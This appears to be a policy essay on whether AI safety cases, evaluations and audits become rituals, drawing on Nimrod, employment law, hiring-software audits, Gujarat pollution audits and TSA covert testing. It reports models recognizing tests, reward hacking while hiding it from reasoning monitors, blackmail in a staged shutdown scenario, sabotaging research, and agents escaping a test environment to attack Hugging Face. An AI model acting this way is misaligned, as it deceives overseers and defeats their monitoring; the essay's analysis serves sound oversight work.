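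The Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, explained why it did so little good. About 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed XV230. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system near the hot pipe. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had taken part in the work, and very few of them knew the safety case existed.

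According to an extract from the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people who prepared the safety case widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they had already reached. An audit might not have helped, because auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance.

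The Nimrod is an imperfect example of a tool that people used faithfully. The review blamed "incompetence, complacency and cynicism" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*), and a more careful team might have found the danger with the same method. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable if people use them properly. He recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the equipment's operators a major role in writing them.

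### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, gave the name "probatively blind" to safety work that makes people more confident even though it could not have revealed a problem. Evidence is probative if it helps to prove something.

How strongly a pass indicates safety depends on how much more often safe models pass than dangerous ones. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the test caught 80% of dangerous models, and a pass lowered the chance of danger from 4% to 0.9%. Suppose the test really catches only 20% of them, but staff don't know this. A pass then lowers the chance of danger only to 3.6%.

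If the company changes nothing else, the weaker test still raises its expected payoff from 1.6 to 2.24. But if it also drops its other safeguards after a pass, as in the earlier example, it takes the extra loss of 200 in 3.2% of cases. Its expected payoff then falls to −4.16, which is worse than with no test.

Expert opinion can create the same false confidence. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, note that safety analysts become more confident in an estimate when they consult experts, combine several opinions, or use a formal technique to do so. None of these steps guarantees that the experts can predict the risk. AI developers often add expert assessments to their automated tests, and those assessments call for the same caution.

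### Scores that reach the ceiling

A test saturates when the best models get nearly everything right and it can no longer distinguish between them. If two models answer 97 and 98 of 100 questions correctly, the difference is well within random variation. One of them may still be much better at harder work the test leaves out.

By February 2026, Anthropic's quick biology tests could, for the most part, establish only a minimum for a model's ability. Astra's perfect score on one of OpenAI's hacking tests also established only a minimum for its ability.

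Saturation is most damaging to arguments that a model is safe because it is incapable. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, makes such an argument about scheming, in which a model knowingly and deceptively pursues goals its developer did not intend. To cause severe harm this way, a model would need to understand its own situation and evade oversight about as well as the top 5% of people. The researchers built eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth, and the Gemini 2.5 models did not reach the required level in either. They concluded that these models were very likely incapable of scheming successfully.

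Unlike the Nimrod's safety case, this argument can be defeated by specified results. But it no longer holds once a model passes the tests, and the developer then needs other evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) accordingly includes assessments of the model's alignment and of the overall risk of losing control, alongside the capability tests.

### Models that recognize a test

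A model may behave well only because it recognizes a test. Suppose a model sabotages 5% of tasks when it believes they are real and none when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs, researchers will measure a sabotage rate of 1%. If a later version suspects a test in 98% of test runs, the measured rate will fall to 0.1%, although it is just as dangerous in real use.

Researchers can count how often a model's written reasoning refers to a possible test, but the true rate of suspicion may be higher. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the scenario, and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in what the model writes. OpenAI does not consider metagaming harmful in itself, but a model would need it to get around monitoring. Models may also underperform on purpose, as Astra could when researchers instructed it to.

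Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. According to *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions after reasoning that a scenario was contrived. It typically treated the scenario as a puzzle, like those in hacking contests, or as a simulation without consequences. Developers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

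Test results also depend on the software and instructions around a model. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested how often models attacked computer systems outside their assigned task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions instead of the simpler research set-up. Results from the research set-up would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger to ChatGPT's users, but they were relevant to the danger inside OpenAI because the agents there ran without those protections.

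Some scenarios are too artificial to measure how often a model misbehaves. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, each model had access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the researchers closed off other options until the harmful one was the best one left. Such a test can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how likely the model is to attempt it.

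In July 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticized many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. A control condition repeats the scenario without the supposed cause of the behaviour, such as the threat of a shutdown, to check whether the model behaves differently. They compared the field to 1970s research whose authors read too much into anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. They acknowledged that some studies were better, including one from December 2024 with a strong control condition.

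### Measures that become targets

Developers train models by rewarding high scores, but a model can also earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it, and received the reward, which made similar cheating more likely later. Its high score therefore did not measure the skill the task was meant to teach.

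The same thing can happen to a measure of misconduct. In October 2026 Google reported on a small training run in which a penalty for cheating had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the model's solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
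| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Cheating had probably risen by about a quarter, but counting only the suspicious terms would have suggested that it had fallen by more than half. If the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, it did not disclose 11 of those hacks. With the same number of attempted tasks at the end, it would have hacked about 126 and not disclosed about 46.

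In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the fall. This was one small run, and the model was not part of any product, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cited the result as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

A model may learn to hide its cheating even if nobody penalizes it for mentioning the cheating. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a common penalty for drifting too far from the model's original output. The model learned to cheat while its written reasoning described solving the task properly.

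These results also matter for monitors that read models' reasoning, because such monitors work only if the reasoning remains informative. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant test did not yet exist.

### Tasks that no model has solved

ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, has 898 tasks. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of them (22%), even over many attempts. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, but the unsolved ones may just be very hard.

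The meaning of a score depends on whether the unsolved tasks are impossible or just hard. A model that solves 629 tasks scores 70%. If all 198 unsolved tasks are impossible, the model has solved 90% of the solvable tasks, and the test is close to saturation. If they are just hard, they are the most useful tasks for measuring stronger models.

A test of hacking skill scores a model too low if some tasks are impossible, and too high if the model cheats. OpenAI's agents looked for the solutions online, and a model that finds an answer this way has not shown that it could solve the task itself. The two errors do not necessarily cancel out, and they may affect some models more than others.

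OpenAI also considers the unsolved tasks a significant reason the agents started looking for ways out of the test environment. These tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 because of the escape, not because its scores were hard to interpret.

### What imperfect tests can still do

A test can rank models correctly even if its scores do not predict how often they will misbehave in use. Anthropic measures cheating with tasks that it deliberately makes impossible. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, gives these rates of cheating for two models:

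| Impossible task | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | None against cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Writing code | Not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | None against cheating | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview's cheating rates range from 3.8% to 37.5%, so we can't tell from any one of them how often it would cheat in ordinary work. But it cheated less than Opus 4.6 in all four comparisons, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single rate. On one kind of task, Opus 4.6 cheated more when told not to, perhaps by chance.

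Tests can also reveal failures that nobody had documented. Anthropic found transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged AI research because they objected to the experiment. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. The researchers also examined similar runs, changed parts of the scenario to see what affected the behaviour, and treated the models' written reasoning with caution. A single clear transcript proves that a failure is possible, which is reason enough to look for it elsewhere.

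Developers also discuss the weaknesses of their evidence more openly than the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) acknowledges that the company lacks high confidence in its attempts to bring out a model's full ability to deceive and sabotage. It also considers whether the model could significantly distort the evidence through deception. Such caveats help only if the people deciding about a model take them into account.

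Developers have added better tests, though often after a failure. OpenAI created tests for sycophancy after it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and a test for attacks on outside systems after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Both changes are evidence against the idea that developers keep the same tests regardless of how well they work.

The fourth prediction therefore fits tests of behaviour better than tests of capability. OpenAI already treated its models as capable hackers before the break-in, and the break-in confirmed that they could attack a real company. But its tests had not shown that the agents would do so without anyone asking them to. Capability tests also have serious problems, especially saturation. A developer can often build a harder capability test, but making a behaviour test harder doesn't help if the model recognizes it as a test.

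### What a decision maker should ask for

Anyone who has to approve a release on the strength of an evaluation could ask for five kinds of evidence that it measures the risk:

- **The range of the test.** Evaluators should report how well human experts do, the best score so far, and how many tasks nobody has solved.
- **How the model got its answers.** Someone should read a sample of the transcripts, including successful ones, to look for cheating.
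- **Results under realistic conditions.** Evaluators can repeat a behaviour test with the product's usual instructions and safeguards, and with fewer signs that it is a test. If the results change a lot, the original result is a poor guide to real use.
- **Whether training used the measure.** If it did, evaluators need a separate measure that the model had no incentive to influence. Google could detect the silent hacks because it also examined the model's solutions.
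- **A comparison with later behaviour.** Before release, the developer can write down how often it expects a problem, then check this against what happens in use.

Evaluators can also check a safety test by running it on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw. Anthropic's pilot report includes trials of this kind. If a test catches all of 20 independent planted faults, its miss rate for such faults is probably below about 14%, because a test that missed 14% would catch all 20 only about 5% of the time. Faults that arise by accident may be harder to find, so the miss rate for them could be higher. If a test misses most of the planted faults, passing it is not good evidence that a model is safe.

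## Do laws and outside audits make the tools matter more?

AI developers wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily and can loosen them. A law could hold developers to their promises, and outside auditors could check whether they keep them. The fifth prediction was that laws and audits would reward developers more for their documents than for the documents' effects. U.S. employment law offers decades of evidence on this, because courts have often had to decide what an employer's written policies prove.

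### How a policy came to count as compliance

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race or sex, among other things, but it doesn't say what they must do to prevent discrimination. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers filled this gap. She called her theory legal endogeneity, because the organizations that a law regulates end up shaping what the law means:

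1. Legislators pass a vague law.
2. Employers respond with visible structures, such as antidiscrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures.
3. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these structures from one employer to the next. Lawyers assure their clients that the structures will protect them in court.
4. Many employers leave daily practice as it was, for example by giving the equal-opportunity officer no authority.
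5. Employers' lawyers present the structures to judges as evidence of fairness, and judges come to accept them without asking whether they work.
6. Employers learn that even an ineffective structure protects them, so they have little reason to improve it.

*Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990) found that the number of grievance procedures for nonunion employees grew exponentially between 1964 and 1983. To test the later steps, *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) looked for deference in 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. A judge defers by treating a structure as evidence of fairness without seriously examining whether it is adequate.

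*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to study who won. Judges deferred to employers' structures in 20–30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it was associated with about 67% lower odds that the employee would win anything. An employee with an even chance of winning would have a 25% chance after one deferral. Structures that a judge had examined and found adequate were associated with 70% lower odds, so an unexamined policy helped employers almost as much as an approved one.

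One case from 2000 shows how far courts could defer to employers' policies. An employee accused her supervisor of harassment, and the employer pointed to its complaint procedure. The procedure required her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but ruled for the employer, because "any reasonable policy will do".

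Judges may sometimes decide for the employer first and then mention the policy to justify the decision. Krieger and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they doubt it explains the whole pattern. The pattern was strongest for liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favor employees. It also held in early rulings in which judges are not allowed to draw inferences against the employee.

Some structures do work. Krieger and colleagues cite research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, who found that agreements with goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. The agreements specified a result, and the government held employers accountable for it.

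### Auditing the controls

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors tend to check an organization's systems of control rather than the outcomes those systems are supposed to produce. Outcomes can be hard to measure, and judging them may take expertise the auditor lacks. Procedures, minutes and signatures are easier to inspect, so organizations produce more of them. An auditor might confirm that a hospital has an infection policy and that nurses sign the form it requires, without counting infections.

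Auditing controls can still be useful. At JPMorgan, an outside auditor could have found that the new risk model depended on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. But an audit of controls gives little protection when people follow a procedure that does not work.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen job applicants have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a low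 ratio can still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. With some help from the employers, the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices, so about 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other 95% may not have broken the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them. An employer may also be silent because it has no such software, is waiting for an auditor, sent its notices by email, or is hiding a bad result. The researchers call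 this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell from an employer's silence whether it has broken the law.

The definition also gives employers a reason to say that the software they pay for has little influence on whom they hire, because they can then avoid the audit. Some may be telling the truth, since many organizations ignore their tools, but an outsider would have to observe the hiring decisions to know.

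The published results may make the tools on the market look better than they are. Only 9 of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools, possibly most, fall below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding a bad result can be rational, because the maximum fine is about $547,500 a year, while publishing the result could help applicants win a much larger lawsuit.

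Later evidence is similar. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and, by November 2024, had found 116 audits, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Many of the audits were missing data on applicants' race or sex, which could have hidden ratios below 0.8.

The city did little to correct this. New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations,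 including demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires its more polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit three times, measure pollution in the air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator. On paper, the rules include sensible safeguards, such as barring an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and letting the regulator ban auditors who file false reports.

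But factories chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality, which makes the audits a ritual by the definition used here.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four changes:

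- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose figures agreed best with the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest people.

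Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the reformed system than at the others, and the dirtiest factories improved most. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator reserved the harshest ones, which could include cutting off the electricity, for factories far over the limit, and those factories had more reason to fear them once the regulator could expect accurate reports.

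Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They think the changes reinforce one another. Higher pay alone would let a dishonest auditor keep the difference, and with repeat measurements alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. Repeating one reading in five is a stronger deterrent than it seems, because if readings are chosen independently, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that engineers will repeat at least one of them.

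### The rules for AI developers

By December 2026, developers of the most advanced models were subject to state laws in the United States and the European Union's AI Act, and had made voluntary commitments to the White House. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary but explains how developers can meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September.

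| Rule | What the developer must show | Who chooses and pays the assessor | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A document, and conduct that matches it | The developer, if it wants an assessor at all; it must disclose whether it used one | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU Code | A process of testing and reducing risks, usually with outside evaluators | The developer finds the evaluators and normally pays them | Under the AI Act, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
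| White House Accord | A process, with a safety team, an auditor and internal controls | The developer hires the auditor | No legal penalty, because the commitments are voluntary |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring an effect, because outside evaluators must test the model itself. But according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a developer can skip this outside testing if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it cannot find qualified experts. The Accord's timetable seems likely to produce the audits that Power described. The minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after companies must hire their auditors, and those standards will cover controls, not results.

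SB 53 avoids one weakness of New York's hiring law, because a company cannot escape SB 53 by saying that its model has little influence. It applies to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a company as large as OpenAI published no framework, outsiders would know it had broken the law.

The law's content still came largely from the companies. Developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and California required them in 2025. CSIS finds that modest bills that mirror industry practice have become law, while stricter ones have failed. In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, but they removed the requirement before passing the bill. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement from their law after fierce opposition, although Illinois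 has kept one. In Edelman's account, courts took decades to accept employers' structures as compliance, whereas California's legislature wrote the companies' structure into the law from the start.

That can be a reasonable way to regulate a new technology. CSIS describes the process as coevolution, in which companies did not simply dictate the rules, but governments, academics and companies influenced one another. A compulsory framework also gives outsiders a written document to hold the company to.

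### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The first prominent dispute under SB 53 began within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but was treating it as High and "activating the associated safeguards". But the chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026).

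The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company admitted to Fortune that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report.

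OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that is good at hacking but cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape human control. But the company published the clarification alongside the model that benefited from it. It also wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition. The Midas Project, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, objects that developers are writing the standards that others use to grade them. The group is a party to the dispute, but its point holds whichever reading of the framework is correct.

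In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, experts questioned whether the company had properly implemented its internal safeguards against misalignment, Fortune reported. The break-in shows that the disputed safeguards address a real danger, though it cannot settle what the framework required in February.

Before SB 53, a developer that broke its safety framework risked mainly its reputation. Now California can seek penalties, and the law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. But the law could lead developers to promise less, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. They now have a new reason to write "may" instead of "will".

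The fifth prediction therefore fits the text of the American rules well. The main evidence against it is California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the state is seeking penalties after safeguards failed. But the prediction allowed for occasional cases and would be wrong only if authorities regularly sought such penalties.

### What better audits would need

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026 by researchers at many organizations, would change what auditors examine. They would see confidential material, such as training processes and governance records, and interview staff. They would assess the whole company, including how it uses models internally, and their conclusions would expire when the systems changed. The proposal defines four levels of assurance:

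- Level 1 is the best that outside assessors do today. The proposal recommends it as a baseline for all developers of advanced models.
- Level 2 gives auditors more access and makes them less dependent on the company's statements. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The proposal also addresses some of the problems that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal calls for urgent work on alternatives to having developers pay their own auditors, but does not choose one.

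OpenAI's plan for a federal law, published in June 2026, would keep the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, because each large developer would hire its own auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that such an audit does not test whether the developer's public report is complete. The government would evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them. A developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline, so the check would be weakest when the government had the most work. The plan avoids giving one agency control over every release, and it would require developers to publish the findings and explain how they responded. Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

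Khan suggests the government could assess developers itself, since there are only about five leading ones. That would remove the conflict of interest without random assignment or a central fund. The government would still have to recruit experts from the companies it assesses, so it would need rules about conflicts of interest.

Even fully independent auditors need something reliable to measure. In Gujarat, engineers could return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. An AI auditor can repeat a developer's test, but if the model recognizes the test, the second result will be as misleading as the first. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes what the monitor is checking and sees whether the monitor reports the change. An AI regulator could similarly give auditors a model with a planted fault and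 check whether they find it.

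## Which signs would show that a safety tool has become a ritual?

Auditors, regulators and employees rarely learn what a developer would have done without a test or monitor. But they can check its records for signs of whether it uses its tools or keeps them for show. The table lists ten such signs. A company could fake most of them, so the last column matters as much as the others.

| Sign and measure | A ritual predicts | Real use predicts | Who can observe it | How a company could fake it |
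|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Written actions:** share of tests with a dated plan for a bad result | Few plans, or vague ones | Specific plans for most tests | Anyone, if the company publishes them | Choose triggers that no model will reach |
| **Order of events:** share of decisions that came after the results | Results arrive too late to matter | Results arrive in time to change plans | Insiders; outsiders when dates are public | Postpone the formal decision after settling it informally |
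| **Changed plans:** share of bad results that changed something | Almost none | More, especially for the worst results | Insiders; outsiders in part | Count trivial changes |
| **Threshold changes:** direction and timing | Looser as models come close | Changes in both directions, with reasons | Anyone who compares versions | Loosen early, or tighten only cheap requirements |
| **Speed:** time from serious alert to action | Long, or no action | Short | Insiders; outsiders after some incidents | Classify fewer alerts as serious |
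| **Stopping work:** who may do it, and how often they have | Only executives may, or nobody ever has | Staff on duty may, and sometimes do | Insiders | Stop only unimportant work |
| **Planted cases:** share of staged problems that staff catch and act on | Low, or nobody has tried | High, and misses lead to repairs | Whoever plants them | Warn staff, or plant easy cases |
| **Prediction record:** how well results predicted later trouble | Nobody keeps one | Staff keep one and use it to correct the tool | Insiders; outsiders for public incidents | Predict vaguely, or look less hard for trouble |
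| **Discovery:** share of incidents that outsiders found first | High | Low | Regulators; the public in part | Report many trivial incidents found internally |
| **Retirement:** share of useless tests that staff drop or replace | Tests stay after every model passes | Harder tests replace them | Readers of successive model reports | Drop tests with unwelcome results |

The four strongest signs are written actions, planted cases, stopping work and the prediction record. Outsiders can most easily count how often a test has delayed a release, which is a form of changed plans, but this count proves less than one might expect.

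### How much does a record without delays prove?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool in real use delays 15% of releases and a ritual delays 1%. If a company makes ten independent releases, the chances of no delay at all are:

Real use: 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.197

Ritual: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

The record is 0.904 ÷ 0.197 ≈ 4.6 times as likely if the tool is a ritual. The chances of exactly one delay are:

Real use: 10 × 0.15 × 0.85⁹ ≈ 0.347

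Ritual: 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.091

One delay therefore favours real use by about 3.8 to 1.

These ratios show how far an observer should change their mind, so the conclusion also depends on what they thought before. After ten releases without a delay, someone who initially saw a 20% chance that the tool was a ritual should raise that to about 53%, while someone who started at 50% should reach 82%. The evidence would favour ritual by more than 20 to 1 only after 20 such releases.

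The answer also depends on assumptions that an outsider usually can't check:

| Assumption | No delay in ten releases | Exactly one delay |
|---|---|---|
| As above | Favours ritual, 4.6 to 1 | Favours real use, 3.8 to 1 |
| All ten models were safe, and a tool in real use delays 2% of safe models | Favours ritual, 1.1 to 1 | Favours real use, 1.8 to 1 |
| Outsiders learn of only one delay in three | Favours ritual, 1.6 to 1 | Favours real use, 9.7 to 1 |
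| Another 10% of releases are late for unrelated reasons | Favours ritual, 4.6 to 1 | Favours ritual, 1.8 to 1 |

If the models were safe, even a good tool would have had almost nothing to stop, so the lack of delays is almost no evidence that the tool has become a ritual. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that all ten models were safe should use a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 to 1.

Companies may hide delays, so a reported delay is stronger evidence that a safety tool is really used than a lack of reported delays is that the tool has become a ritual. This assumes that companies whose tools are rituals are no more eager than others to publicize their delays.

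Some delays have unrelated causes, such as software faults or a shortage of chips. Including them leaves the first ratio unchanged, because both kinds of company are equally likely to avoid them, but a single delay of unknown cause now favours ritual. A company with a working tool would expect 2.35 delays in ten releases and a company with a ritual would expect 1.09, so one delay is closer to the number expected with a ritual. Even a public delay is therefore weak evidence unless the company can show what caused it. The cause was hard to show even for Astra, which OpenAI delayed after both a worrying evaluation and a break-in.

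### Actions written down in advance

A written plan removes much of this guesswork because it shows which releases a test result should have affected. A useful plan names the test, the result, the action and the person responsible. For example, if a model completes more than 30% of a set of hacking tasks, the plan might require the head of security to hold the release until outside testers have spent ten days attacking the new filters. A promise that results "will inform our safeguards" doesn't commit anyone to a specific action.

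Suppose that when a result calls for the action a company has written down, the company takes it 90% of the time if its tool works and 10% of the time if the tool has become a ritual. Taking the action once is then 9 to 1 evidence that the tool works, and failing to take it is equally strong evidence of a ritual. Either is stronger evidence than ten releases without a delay.

A company could make this sign useless by choosing triggers that no model will reach. Before the test, staff should therefore write down how likely they think a model is to reach each trigger. If they put the chance at 0.1% per release, there is only about a 1% chance that any of ten releases will reach it. Such a trigger may still be worthwhile for an extreme danger, but if all of a company's triggers are this unlikely, it has promised very little.

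Outside reviewers also need to know which decision a safety case should support, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that developers tell them. The paper draws on an outside review of the argument, made in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, that Google DeepMind's models were incapable of scheming. It also recommends that the organization releasing a model be the author of any safety case behind the release, since that organization takes responsibility for the release.

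### Planted cases

A planted case is a staged problem that staff should catch without knowing it is staged. An AI developer could insert a harmless record of an agent apparently escaping from its test environment, then see whether anyone stops the run. This tests both the monitor and the staff's response to it. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of planted escapes, staff read 80% of those alerts in time, and they stop the run in half of the cases they read. A test of the monitor alone would give a score of 90%, but only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of the escapes would end in a stop.

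American airports have used planted cases for decades. Undercover testers from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, try to carry guns and fake bombs past the screeners. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these tests in *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019).

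TSA had local staff and a headquarters team run the same tests, and GAO compared the results of about 15,600 of them. At passenger checkpoints, the local teams reported higher detection rates than the headquarters team in all three six-month periods, and each time the gap exceeded TSA's own limit for trustworthy results. GAO saw likely reasons for the gap. At one airport, the official in charge of the local tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said that staff often recognized a test because the testers always used the same bag.

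A different TSA office took more care. Its testers notified an airport's security director just before they began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round because word would spread. The office also decided before testing which results it would discard, so nobody could later drop the inconvenient ones.

People can recognize a test even when software runs it. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) describes a program that projected images of fictional weapons onto X-ray screens. Early versions did this at fixed intervals, and screeners learned when to expect an image. Some images also appeared when no bag was in the machine.

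A testing programme can also become largely a ritual if nobody fixes the weaknesses it finds, even when nobody hides the results. Before September 11, 2001, a small "Red Team" at the Federal Aviation Administration covertly tested airport security and found high failure rates throughout its existence. According to the Inspector General, headquarters sent airlines letters and fines but did not track whether anyone had fixed the problems, and screening showed no sustained improvement. A former team member alleged a cover-up. The Inspector General found no evidence of one, but the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, concluded that the programme was "grossly mismanaged".

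In 2015 TSA created a process for fixing the weaknesses that covert tests revealed. Its testers submitted nine, and TSA took up to seven months just to assign an office to begin work on each. By June 2019 it had not closed any of the nine, according to GAO (2019).

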